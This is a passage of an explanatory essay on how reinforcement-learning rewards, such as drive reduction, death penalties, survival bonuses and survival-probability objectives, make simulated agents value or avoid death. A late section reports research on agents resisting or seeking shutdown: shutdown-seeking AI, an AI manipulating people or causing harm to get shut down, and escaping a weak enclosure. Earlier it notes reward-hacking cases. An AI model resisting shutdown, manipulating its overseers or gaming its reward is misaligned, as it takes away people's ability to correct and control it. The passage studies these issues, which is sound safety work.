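A restart can go wrong in another way if the program leaves the jump in drive that it causes out of the reward. Suppose every episode starts at an energy of 20. The animal eats for a reward of 30, steps off a cliff for a reward of zero, wakes up hungry and eats for another 30. By repeating this, it can reach a return of about 158, whereas a single life that starts at 20 can bring at most 30. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recounts a similar failure from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a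 simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly.

### Why correct reward shaping makes death attractive

Reward shaping explains why these treatments differ so much. Drive-reduction reward is the drive cost multiplied by 1 − γ, plus a shaping reward whose potential is minus the drive. In an endless life, this shaping reward doesn't affect the best policy. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that potential-based shaping rewards are the only extra rewards guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged without further assumptions about the environment.

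Episodes that end need more care. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if an episode ends after k steps, shaping changes its return as follows:

return with shaping = return without shaping + γᵏ × (final potential) − (initial potential)

The agent can't change its initial potential, but it can often influence where and when the episode ends. In one of Grześ's examples, an agent chooses between two exits. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. Without shaping, the agent takes the first exit. Shaping makes the exits worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent takes the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

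This is why the standard fix is to set the final potential to zero. Withholding the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested, only moves the problem back a step, because the states just before the end can have different potentials too. Likewise, if a program gave no reward for the step on which an animal dies, the animal's drive would in effect stay at its value from one step earlier.

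Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, give a more general condition for shaping with potentials, which is that the term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. For an agent that can affect when it dies, this means in practice that the final potential has to be zero. A constant such as −10 wouldn't do, because its weight, γᵏ, depends on how long the agent lives. (A constant like this is in effect a death penalty.)

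According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), the final potential must also be zero when a training episode ends only because time has run out. If a learning algorithm assigns no value to anything after the time limit, it treats reaching the limit the same way as dying.

For drive-reduction reward, the term left over is −γᵏDₖ. Setting the potential of the dead state to zero, which means setting its drive to zero, removes this term, and the best policy is then the best policy for the drive cost. The zero normally helps because it protects the original objective from the shaping. Here the original objective is to minimize drive cost, and a dead agent accumulates none. Each further step spent away from the setpoint adds drive cost, so the agent should die as soon as it can, provided that reaching death doesn't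 add more drive cost than it avoids.

Starvation reduces the agent's return only because a frozen drive violates the condition on the final potential. In most applications of shaping, the leftover term is an error, but here it represents the total drive penalty the agent would have accumulated if it had stayed alive in its final condition.

Some designers leave such a term in on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* considers tasks that reward only reaching a goal. If the final potential is always zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, so the agent can't tell from its returns which attempts came closer. The paper's method therefore keeps nonzero final potentials during exploration and trains a separate policy on the original rewards to recover the right solution. With drive-reduction reward, the drive frozen at death likewise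 makes dying far from the setpoint worse than dying close to it. But no later step corrects the side effect, which is that dying at the setpoint gives a higher return than dying anywhere else.

An agent can also get the same incentives from a penalty on its drive at each step, if the penalty continues after it dies. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes a method for learning from demonstrations that learns a reward for the state after an episode ends. If that reward is r at every step forever, it adds γr/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last step. Suppose the agent's reward at each step is −(1 − γ) times its drive, and it stays fixed after death at the value for the last drive, Dₖ, so that r = −(1 − γ)Dₖ. The added amount is then −γDₖ. Together with the −(1 − γ)Dₖ for the fatal step, this gives −Dₖ, which is what the frozen drive contributes before discounting.

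Death therefore matters a great deal for algorithms that learn from the level of drive instead of the change in drive. Laurencon and colleagues make this substitution in continuous time, which does no harm if the agent never dies. If the agent can die at time t, integrating by parts leaves an extra term of −γᵗD(t) in the return from drive-reduction reward. Their algorithm estimates the discounted drive, which lacks this term. If the estimate stopped at death, the algorithm would favor policies that lead to early death, even when drive-reduction reward would favor staying alive.

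### Agents whose rewards are all positive or all negative

Death can also be worth zero to an agent without drives. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than one. The paper interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, since a dead agent observes nothing.

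They then compare a world where the agent may stop receiving observations with one where, with the same probability, it instead enters a permanent state with a reward of zero. Every policy has the same value in both worlds, because the permanent state adds only zeros to the sum of rewards. An agent therefore needs no representation of death to act as if death had a value of zero.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the shortfall can express ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as the chance of death, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death. This is a problem for claims about what AIXI believes, but not for the comparison between the two worlds, because a simulated animal's rewards do stop when it starves.

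Two theorems about certain death follow. An action that is certain to kill the agent immediately has a value of zero. If the agent's rewards are bounded and never negative, it will not take such an action, because any action whose value isn't zero must have a positive value. If its rewards are bounded and always negative, it will take such an action when one is available, because every action that might leave it alive has a negative value.

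Both theorems assume that the agent knows the true probabilities in its environment and always has at least one action with a nonzero value. They also concern only deaths that are certain and immediate. An agent with only positive rewards may still take large risks, as an example from Wyeth and Hutter shows. A safe action gives a reward of 1 and a dangerous one gives 2, but the dangerous one has an even chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of one half, and the weight halves with each later step. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. But if the dangerous action gave a reward of 4, always choosing it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept an even chance of death at every step.

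Martin and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward can change how an agent values death. Subtracting 1 from every reward, for example, shifts a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0. This would not affect the choices of an agent that could never die. If the agent can die, the shift turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best, because the value of death stays at zero while the value of staying alive falls. Müller and Kudenko make the same point about episodes in general and note that earlier work on shifting rewards had overlooked it.

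*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave early. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, so it should leave. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward leaving early does well on the second task and badly on the first. The pair is useful because the second task alone could make this bias look like skill.

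The drive cost is never positive, and the example animal can't keep it at zero for long, so every life it could live has a negative value. By the same reasoning as in the theorem on negative rewards, the animal should take any certain, immediate death that carries no further penalty.

Drive-reduction reward can be positive or negative, so neither theorem covers it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) finds that positive rewards bias agents towards survival, negative rewards bias them towards ending the episode, and rewards that can take either sign avoid both biases. This doesn't show that drive-reduction reward leaves an agent neutral about death, because the paper studies rewards that an algorithm learns from demonstrations, and these can adapt to what the demonstrator did. In drive reduction, the positive and negative rewards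 have a fixed relation to each other. An agent at its setpoint incurs losses before any gains, so the sum of its rewards is negative unless it stays there for good.

The assumption that the agent knows its environment matters too. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, which has to learn, becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. Only its own death would be evidence against this, and it can't learn from that. If the environment is computable, the agent's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that other paths are deadly. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, for example, it has gathered no misleading evidence that jumping is safe.

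Training over many episodes gets around this problem, because the program records each death and uses the record to improve the policy for the next life. What the agent learns from a death depends on the reward recorded for it. If the drive is frozen at death and an animal at its setpoint falls off a cliff, the program records a reward of zero for the final step and nothing after it. That is better than any record of a life that continued.

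## How do explicit death penalties change the value of staying alive?

To make an agent avoid cliffs when it is already at its setpoint, a designer has to make death worse for it. They can assign a high drive to the dead state, give a one-time penalty for dying, or reward the agent for every step it is alive. Each method can make the agent prefer living to immediate death. But as long as the added drive, penalty or reward is finite, the agent will still accept a small enough risk of death in exchange for comfort.

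### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the program gives the dead state a fixed drive, whatever the agent's drive was just before it died. The return from dying at once is then the current drive minus the dead-state drive, and the return from living on is the current drive minus the average future drive. Since the current drive is the same in both, the agent prefers living exactly when the dead-state drive is higher than its average future drive.

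For the example animal with food always within reach and γ at 0.9, the average future drive peaks at about 10.6, when its energy is 40, so a dead-state drive of 11 is enough to make staying alive better than dying. In a harsher world, the dead-state drive must be higher. If the animal's energy is 20 and plentiful food is ten steps away, its average future drive is about 26. With a dead-state drive of 20, walking to the food returns about 4 and dying at once returns 10, because death counts as partial relief from hunger. A dead-state drive of 50, the maximum, prevents this in any world. It doesn't increase the penalty for starving, since a starved animal's drive is 50 anyway, but it means that a well-fed animal that falls from a cliff also ends with a drive of 50.

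The same rule applies to the emotional robots whose well-being is a constant minus the drive. If such a robot is rewarded with its well-being at each step and gets zero reward after death, it prefers living when the constant is higher than its average future drive.

Alternatively, the program can leave the drive as it was and subtract a lump penalty, P, on the fatal step. If the death doesn't itself change the drive, its return is −P, so the agent prefers living when:

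P > average future drive − current drive

The right-hand side can't be more than the maximum drive. A penalty above 50 therefore always deters the example animal from certain, immediate death.

A survival bonus, b, is a fixed reward for every step the agent is alive. If the agent dies on step k and gets no bonus for that step, its bonuses add up to:

b(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻²) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵏ⁻¹ × b/(1 − γ)

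The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. The second term equals the amount that a one-time penalty of b/(1 − γ) on step k would subtract. A bonus of 1 with γ at 0.99 therefore ranks policies the same way as a death penalty of 100.

The table shows the smallest values that make the example animal prefer its normal feeding cycle to immediate death, with γ at 0.9.

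| Energy | Dead-state drive must exceed | Lump penalty must exceed | Survival bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 8.4 | none needed | none needed |
| 50 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| 45 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 35 | 9.1 | none needed | none needed |

Survival bonuses are common in simulated robotics, and their size is easy to underestimate. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains agents with γ at 0.99 on several standard tasks. In one of them, a four-legged "Ant" receives a bonus b of 1 per step, including the step on which it fails. Because failing loses the agent only the bonuses after that step, the equivalent death penalty is γb/(1 − γ), or 99, although no death penalty appears in the reward. Raising γ to 0.999 to make the agent plan further ahead, while leaving the bonus at 1, would raise the equivalent penalty about tenfold.

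### What a finite penalty leaves open

A penalty P large enough to deter certain death gives life a finite value, so the agent will still risk death for a large enough gain. Its loss from dying is P plus the return it would have had from living. Suppose P is 100 and the agent's current drive equals its average future drive, so that living on has a return of zero. The loss from dying is then 100, a 1% risk of death lowers the agent's expected return by 1, and the agent will accept that risk for a gain of just over 1. If it takes the same risk 69 times, it has about a 50% chance of dying.

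In the earlier cliff example, a penalty of 100 lowers the highest risk the hungry animal will accept from about 44% to about 8%. With γ at 0.99, it lowers that limit from about 5% to about 1%. The animal becomes much more careful, but it still risks its life to eat four steps sooner.

Delay weakens the penalty too. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 100 due in 500 steps counts for about 0.66 now. If eating a berry brings the animal a gain of 1 now but is certain to kill it 500 steps later, the animal should still eat it. At that delay, the penalty would have to be about 150 to outweigh a gain of 1, and about 7,600 to outweigh a gain of 50, the largest the animal could ever make.

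### Why a large enough penalty can work perfectly

These figures suggest that a penalty large enough to overcome the longest possible delay could rule out every avoidable death. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty can do this when actions have predictable effects.

The proof relies on the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. The kernel is smaller than the viability zone. If the animal has an energy of 5 and the nearest food is ten steps away, it is in the viability zone because it is still alive, but it is outside the kernel because nothing it can do will save it. To avoid death, an agent must stay in the kernel, which it may leave long before it dies.

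The agent will never choose to leave if leaving always looks worse than staying. For an agent that acts in steps, Massiani and colleagues state a sufficient condition:

best reward for an unsafe action + γ × (best value outside the kernel) < worst reward for a safe action + γ × (worst value inside the kernel)

An action is unsafe here if it takes the agent out of the kernel or keeps it outside. Every path from outside the kernel ends in failure, so the values there include the penalty. If failure comes within T steps, the penalty lowers the agent's return by at least γᵀP, however much reward it collects first. A designer can therefore make the values outside the kernel as low as necessary by raising P. Raising P can't lower the values inside without limit, because from there the agent can always follow a safe policy, which never incurs the penalty.

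Every optimal policy is therefore safe once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold. Raising the penalty further doesn't change what the agent does, because the agent never incurs it. Every optimal policy is also among the best of the safe policies, so the designer could have obtained it by forbidding failure outright.

The penalty needed to deter failure grows exponentially with the time it takes to fail. In an example from the paper, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but earns 1 per unit of time while falling off the near edge. With the paper's settings, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, and about 295 if it takes 5. It therefore helps to penalize the earliest sign that failure is inevitable rather than the failure itself.

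The threshold also depends on the other rewards. In one simulation, a satellite had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it was rewarded only for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty for failure above zero was enough. When the reward instead penalized high speed and thruster use, which are sometimes necessary for safety, the penalty for failure had to be at least 136. Drive-reduction reward can also penalize what survival requires, since an animal may have to go hungry for a while to stay alive.

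The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the time to failure outside the kernel has an upper limit, and that the agent finds an optimal policy. In theory, the example animal can satisfy all three assumptions. Agents that estimate values with neural networks generally don't satisfy the third, because an error in the estimate for a doomed state can spread to safe states that resemble it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such agents.

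### What chance takes away

The proof also assumes that each action has a single, certain outcome. Suppose every trip to food carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall. The animal must eat to live, so no state guarantees its survival and the viability kernel is empty. A penalty of any size then only determines how much hunger the animal will accept to reduce its risk of falling. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random worlds that contain some states where the agent can stay safe whatever happens. Where there are no such states, they suggest limiting the probability of failure instead.

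Penalties are a poor way to impose such a limit. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of zero, or take a reward of 1 and then fail. The designer is willing to let it take the reward 10% of the time. The agent always takes the reward if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the reward gives the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose 10%.

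A more modest goal is to make the chance of death as low as the environment allows. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) calculates a penalty that achieves this for tasks without discounting that eventually end. The penalty is the range of possible rewards multiplied by the longest expected time to an ending, then divided by the agent's control, which is the smallest difference that a choice between two policies makes to the chance of ending safely. An agent with less control therefore needs a larger penalty. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the longest expected time is 10 steps, the penalty is 10 with full control, but 1,000 if some choices change the chance of ending safely by only one percentage point.

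Chance can also come from the agent itself, because many training methods reward it for varying its actions to help it explore. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, showed that no finite penalty makes the resulting policy perfectly safe, because the policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. But a large enough penalty can push the probability of an avoidable fatal action below any chosen level. If the agent always takes its most probable action after training, a finite penalty is again enough to make it safe.

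### Refusing to trade

A designer who doesn't want an agent to trade survival for reward can make survival a constraint. The agent then maximizes reward only over policies that never lead to death. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, build such a constraint into the agent. They first train a backup policy that quickly brings a robot to a small region where a simple controller can provably keep it safe. They then train the main policy, which proposes an action at each step. Before the robot acts, the program replaces the proposal with the nearest action after which the backup policy would still work.

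On a lane-keeping task and a looping maneuver with a simulated drone, this method was safe in every run and outperformed all the alternatives that Yun and colleagues tested. It needs a model of how the robot moves, and its safety guarantee assumes that the model is correct and the motion is not random. The reward function of an agent like this doesn't need a term for death, because the program blocks actions that would lead to it, however much reward they would bring.

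An infinite penalty has the same effect only if the agent has some way to avoid it for certain. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which uses penalties of this kind to train language models, points out that otherwise every policy scores minus infinity. In the world where every trip to food carries a small risk, an animal with an infinite death penalty would have no reason to prefer a careful life to jumping off the cliff.

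Limiting the probability of death avoids this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists uses of such limits in spacecraft landing, intensive care and finance, where failure means bankruptcy. The agent still trades survival against reward, but only below the limit. If the limit is 1% over a lifetime, no reward can justify a risk of 2%. Risk below the limit carries no penalty, so an agent whose safest policy has a 0.2% risk of death will accept a 0.9% risk for a slightly better meal.

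A lexicographic ordering is stricter, because the second goal matters only when options tie on the first. An animal that put survival first and comfort second would choose the path with the lowest chance of death, and would consider hunger only if two paths were equally safe. When actions have certain outcomes, ties are common because many policies avoid death completely, and the ordering gives the same behavior as a penalty above Massiani and colleagues' threshold. When outcomes are random, exact ties are rare, so comfort would rarely affect what the animal did. It would walk for days to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death. No finite penalty produces this behavior in general, because for any finite penalty some risks are small enough to be worth taking.

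### Side effects in learning

A penalty that is larger than necessary can make learning slower and less reliable in practice, although in theory it does no harm in a predictable world. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in a grid that contained lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Small penalties for entering the lava left the agents unsafe, while large ones made them take longer to settle on a policy. *CSPO* (2026) explains that large penalties can make the estimates that guide learning noisier and the agent too cautious.

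The best penalty size also varies by task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) tested several penalty factors for unsafe actions. All of them gave stable learning for balancing a pendulum, but only the higher ones did for flying a simulated four-rotor drone. In a navigation task with an obstacle between the agent and its goal, a low penalty factor worked best. There, the shortest routes led towards danger, so safety and performance conflicted. Similarly, in *BSO* (2026), which trains language models to avoid unsafe answers, a penalty of 30 worked best, and at 40 or above the models became more cautious without becoming more harmless.

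A larger penalty sometimes makes little difference. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), agents learned to move around an obstacle without touching it. With the collision penalty raised to 5, they passed about 10 mm from the obstacle, no further away than with the default penalty. When the obstacle was larger, only 1 of 10 training runs produced an agent that succeeded safely at least half the time. The paper's method, which adds a reward based on a potential field around the obstacle, produced wider margins. The experiments covered only two penalty sizes, so a still larger one might have helped. But the result makes sense, because a collision penalty gives an agent that never collides no reason to keep its distance. A drive that rises as an animal approaches danger would provide that reason at every step.

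Survival bonuses have the side effect of rewarding the agent for postponing every ending, including success. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* showed this for imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. A second network supplies the reward by judging how closely the agent's behavior resembles the demonstrations. A common version of this reward is always positive, so it contains a hidden survival bonus. In the paper's smallest example, an expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent that returns to the first state once before finishing earns about 1.06, while the expert's route earns about 0.77.

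The same paper found that a hidden bonus for survival can be mistaken for skill learned from demonstrations. The researchers replaced the judging network with an untrained one that gave every action the same score, so the agent had no information about the demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, this left only a constant reward for not falling. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that had directly copied the expert's actions.

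In Hopper, an agent can also collect a survival bonus without doing anything useful. Massiani and colleagues trained Hopper agents with the usual bonus and a penalty of 500 for failing, and increased the reward for varied actions. Some agents learned to hop forward as intended, while others stood still and collected the bonus, which was probably the safest thing to do. A homeostatic agent is partly protected from this because its drive rises if it stands still for too long, but with a large enough bonus it would value eating only as a way to stay alive.

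### When shutdown counts as death

If a program treats shutdown like death, the same thresholds determine whether an agent resists it or seeks it. For a cleaning robot whose battery works like the example animal's energy, shutdown without a penalty raises the robot's return when the battery is at 50 and lowers it at 35. With a penalty of 100, the robot has a reason to resist shutdown at every battery level. At 50, it would give up as much as 93 units of reward to keep running.

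A designer might prefer a robot that is indifferent to shutdown. This would take a penalty of 6.7 at a battery level of 50, a penalty of 4.5 at 45 and a reward of 5.9 at 35, so no fixed penalty would work. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved much more generally that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. To solve this, Soares and colleagues proposed adjusting the agent's goals so that it is always exactly indifferent. For the robot, this would mean offsetting whatever it would gain or lose by shutting down at each moment.

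Martin and colleagues proposed using the imbalance as a safeguard. An agent with only negative rewards seeks death, so a potentially dangerous agent built this way would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Other safeguards of this kind rely on a rule that a clever agent might find a way around, while this one relies on the agent's own incentive to stop. With drive-reduction reward, a designer could create much the same incentive by giving the dead state a drive of zero. Martin and colleagues called the proposal tentative and noted that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous unless it had a safe way to die.

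*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that switches itself off as fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, try to make such an agent useful by putting shutdown out of its reach. For example, a designer worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. An AI that can't hack would do the tasks. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut down before using its new ability for anything else.

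They give two further reasons to choose shutdown as a goal. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and an agent that achieves it can't do anything more. An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips might never be quite certain it had succeeded, and could keep using resources to check. An AI that has shut down can't do this, although it might take drastic steps beforehand to make sure the shutdown works.

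Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent like this would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by behaving badly. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure would end with the AI switched off, so the designer could adjust its environment and try again. They suggest, for instance, a slow shutdown that first removes most of the AI's computing power, so that misbehaving is no longer the quickest way to get shut down. This reply is persuasive when the bad behavior is merely annoying, but less so when the AI's quickest route to shutdown is to do something so harmful that people have to stop it, because the harm would happen before the designer could adjust anything.

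Training might also produce a slightly different goal. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI might come to care about pressing the button, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent that receives some reward for each step towards shutdown may stay on indefinitely to collect more of them.

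Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the idea a lexicographic form, with shutdown as the primary goal and the useful task as the secondary one. The AI runs inside two nested enclosures, with the shutdown button between them. The inner enclosure is made weak so that any worrying ability would let the AI escape it and reach the button. The proof that this prevents dangerous AI requires some strong assumptions. Every dangerous ability must have a weaker form that opens the inner enclosure, and developers must test an AI at that level before they build a stronger one. The AI must then press the button at once, and the developers must not go on to build a stronger AI. The last assumption may be the hardest to rely on, since a company whose AI kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure and continue.

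All these measures give up some of an AI's usefulness for safety. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that knowing where resistance to shutdown comes from, and how far it goes, would help designers decide whether the added safety justifies the lost usefulness. For an agent that maximizes drive-reduction reward with a lump penalty for shutdown, the designer can at least write down a formula for this resistance. The most the agent would give up to stay on is the penalty plus its current drive, minus its average future drive.

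## What if the probability of staying alive is itself the objective?

Penalties and bonuses add survival to a reward that is otherwise about comfort. A designer can instead drop comfort and score only the agent's chance of staying alive, so its energy level matters only for how it affects that chance. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, showed how to do this with ordinary reinforcement learning.

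### From survival probability to reward

Yoshida's agent has an alive flag, which is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 when it is dead. At each step, the agent's state determines the probability, p, that the flag will still be 1 at the next step. The agent's objective is to maximize the probability that the flag stays at 1 for every step up to some horizon.

This removes the sharp edge of the viability zone. The example animal always survives at an energy of 1 and always dies at 0, whereas in Yoshida's model p falls as the agent's condition gets worse but never reaches zero.

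If the agent goes through a particular series of states, its chance of surviving all of them is p₀ × p₁ × p₂ and so on. Reinforcement learning adds rewards rather than multiplying them, but logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …) = log p₀ + log p₁ + log p₂ + …

If the reward for each step is log p, the total reward is the log of the agent's chance of surviving that series of states.

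Usually a policy can lead to many different series of states, and its survival probability is the average over all of them. The log of an average is never less than the average of the logs, so:

log(survival probability of the policy) ≥ expected value of (log p₀ + log p₁ + log p₂ + …)

The right-hand side, called a variational lower bound, is an expected sum of rewards, so any standard learning algorithm can try to maximize it.

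Yoshida derives the bound from a procedure that alternates between two steps. The agent first looks for a trial policy that scores well on expected rewards minus a penalty for producing different sequences of states than its current policy. It then adopts the trial policy, which removes the penalty and leaves only the expected rewards. The procedure needs a model of the environment, so Yoshida suggests that an agent without one should maximize the expected rewards directly.

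### Food and poison on a grid

Yoshida tested the reward in a 3-by-3 grid with one food object and one poisonous object. The agent has a battery that runs from 0 to 100 and loses 1 unit per step, and eating food adds 5. At battery level E, the agent survives the next step with probability exp(−(E − 60)²/1000). Eating poison halves this probability. The agent can see where both objects are but doesn't know at first which one is food.

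| Battery | Survival probability | Reward | Reward after eating poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 50 | 0.90 | −0.1 | −0.79 |
| 40 | 0.67 | −0.4 | −1.09 |
| 20 | 0.20 | −1.6 | −2.29 |
| 0 | 0.03 | −3.6 | −4.29 |

At a battery level of 20, for example, (20 − 60)²/1000 is 1.6, so the survival probability is exp(−1.6), or about 0.20, and the reward is −1.6. Food never brings a positive reward. A meal that raises the battery from 20 to 25 only makes the next reward less negative, about −1.2.

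Every episode started with the battery at 60 and ended when the agent died. After every 1,000 episodes of training, Yoshida paused learning and tested the agent in 1,000 more. The agent's median lifetime grew during training, while an agent that moved at random lasted no more than about 25 steps. The trained agent ate more food and kept its battery near 60. It ate no poison in at least half of its test episodes.

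The poison in the experiment doesn't change the battery level, so an agent with drive-reduction reward would have no reason to avoid it if the battery were its only internal variable, just as the example animal at its setpoint has no reason to avoid a cliff. With Yoshida's reward, poison lowers the reward by 0.69 at every battery level, as much as a battery level 26 units away from 60 does. The reward can cover any cause of death that the survival probability takes into account.

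An agent can't learn its probability of staying alive from its own death. Yoshida suggests that animals may get this probability through evolution.

Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, applied the same idea to the homeostat, a machine the cybernetician Ross Ashby designed to keep its essential variables stable in any environment. Ashby's machine searched for suitable settings at random, which doesn't work for larger problems. Yoshida redefined its aim as surviving for many steps and replaced the random search with reinforcement learning. The resulting agents learned to eat food and avoid poison, including when they had to rely on visual input.

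### When the lower bound picks the wrong policy

An agent that maximizes the lower bound doesn't always maximize its chance of survival. Suppose a traveler can take a valley route, which gives a 50% chance of survival, or a mountain pass. The pass has a 60% chance of good weather, in which the traveler has a 90% chance of survival. In bad weather, that chance is only 1%. The pass therefore gives a survival probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 54.4%, so it is the better route.

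The average log is −0.69 for the valley and −1.91 for the pass, so an agent with Yoshida's reward would choose the valley. It would give up a chance of survival about four percentage points higher to avoid the risk of an almost hopeless position.

This preference can become extreme. If the chance of surviving bad weather were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the pass would still give a 54% chance of survival, but its average log would fall to −5.59. If bad weather were always fatal, the average log would be minus infinity. Yoshida's method therefore can't handle the example animal's sharp limits without softening them first.

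The gap between the bound and the true value depends on how much the survivors differ from everyone who set out. More than 99% of the travelers who survive the pass have good weather, compared with 60% of those who set out. If a policy always leads to the same series of states, there is no gap. The gap matters little when risks are small, because the reward, log p, is then very close to minus the probability of dying. For a 1% risk of death, it is −0.01005.

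### Why the rewards have to continue after death

All of Yoshida's rewards are zero or negative, and an agent with only negative rewards can gain by dying if death stops them. The derivation avoids this problem because every series of states has the same length. The alive flag doesn't affect which states come next, so the sum includes the reward for every step up to the horizon, even if the agent dies before then.

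Yoshida's experiment departed from the derivation by ending each episode at death, which could matter. Suppose an agent must take a step that it has a 10% chance of surviving, and it can eat poison first. The poison lowers its chance of surviving both steps from 10% to 5%. If the program counts both steps in full, eating the poison lowers the total reward from −2.3 to −3.0, so the agent leaves it alone. But if the program stops counting at death, there is a 50% chance that the poison kills the agent before it incurs the −2.3. Its expected total with poison is −0.69 − 0.5 × 2.3, or about −1.84, so it does better by eating the poison.

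The agent in the experiment probably avoided this problem because its life was fairly safe. At the experiment's γ of 0.95, eating poison can be worthwhile only if the agent's expected loss over the rest of its life is at least 1.46. For an agent that keeps its battery within 10 units of 60 and eats no poison, the expected loss is below 0.72.

When the risk of dying on each step is small, Yoshida's reward is roughly minus the probability of dying on that step. Because the episode stops at death, the expected total is roughly the same as with a single death penalty of 1. The experiment was therefore close to training an agent with a small death penalty and no other reward. Such an agent tries to put off death only because of discounting. Without discounting, an agent that was certain to die eventually would have no reason to delay death.

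### Scoring survival without logarithms

A program can avoid both problems by using the probability of survival as its objective. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) does this for patients in intensive care. The value of a treatment is the patient's chance of surviving the current step multiplied by the expected value of the state that follows. Release from intensive care has a value of 1 and death has a value of 0, so the value of any state is the probability that the patient will leave intensive care alive.

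This method gives the mountain pass its correct value of 0.544, and dying can't increase the total reward because no reward is negative. The survival probability also serves as the discount factor, which can vary with the state and action.

Nanayakkara applied the method to the records of 18,472 patients with sepsis, 1,828 of whom died. A neural network first estimated the risk of death in each hour. The paper compares the method with standard reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for release and −1 for death. When both sets of values were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard method's median for patients in the last 24 hours before death was still above 0.75. The new method separated these patients from the survivors much more clearly. Nanayakkara doesn't claim that the new method recommends better treatments, because old records don't provide a satisfactory way to test that.

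The paper also notes that survivors of sepsis often return to the hospital and have a reduced life expectancy. An objective that counts only whether patients leave the hospital alive treats a patient who barely survives the same as one who recovers fully. Similarly, Yoshida's objective doesn't distinguish between reaching the horizon with a full battery and with an almost empty one.

An animal has no equivalent of release. If it faces even a small constant risk of death at every step, its chance of living forever is zero whatever it does, so a designer needs a finite horizon or a different measure. Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum (2024), in *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, used expected lifespan, which is equivalent to an undiscounted survival bonus of 1 per step.

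The simulated flies meet an odor every day and risk death if they approach it. They can learn to avoid it by forming either a memory that takes little energy but fades within days or a lasting memory that takes more. Low energy also raises the risk of death, from about 2% a day with a full reserve to 14% with half a reserve. The flies lived longer when they switched between the two kinds of memory depending on their energy reserve and on how much the outcome differed from what they expected.

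These flies discount the future even though the model has no discount factor. A danger 30 days away reduces a fly's expected lifespan very little, because the fly will probably be dead by then. Hungry flies discount more steeply because they are likely to die sooner. This supports the reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's paper who thought animals discount because the future is uncertain.

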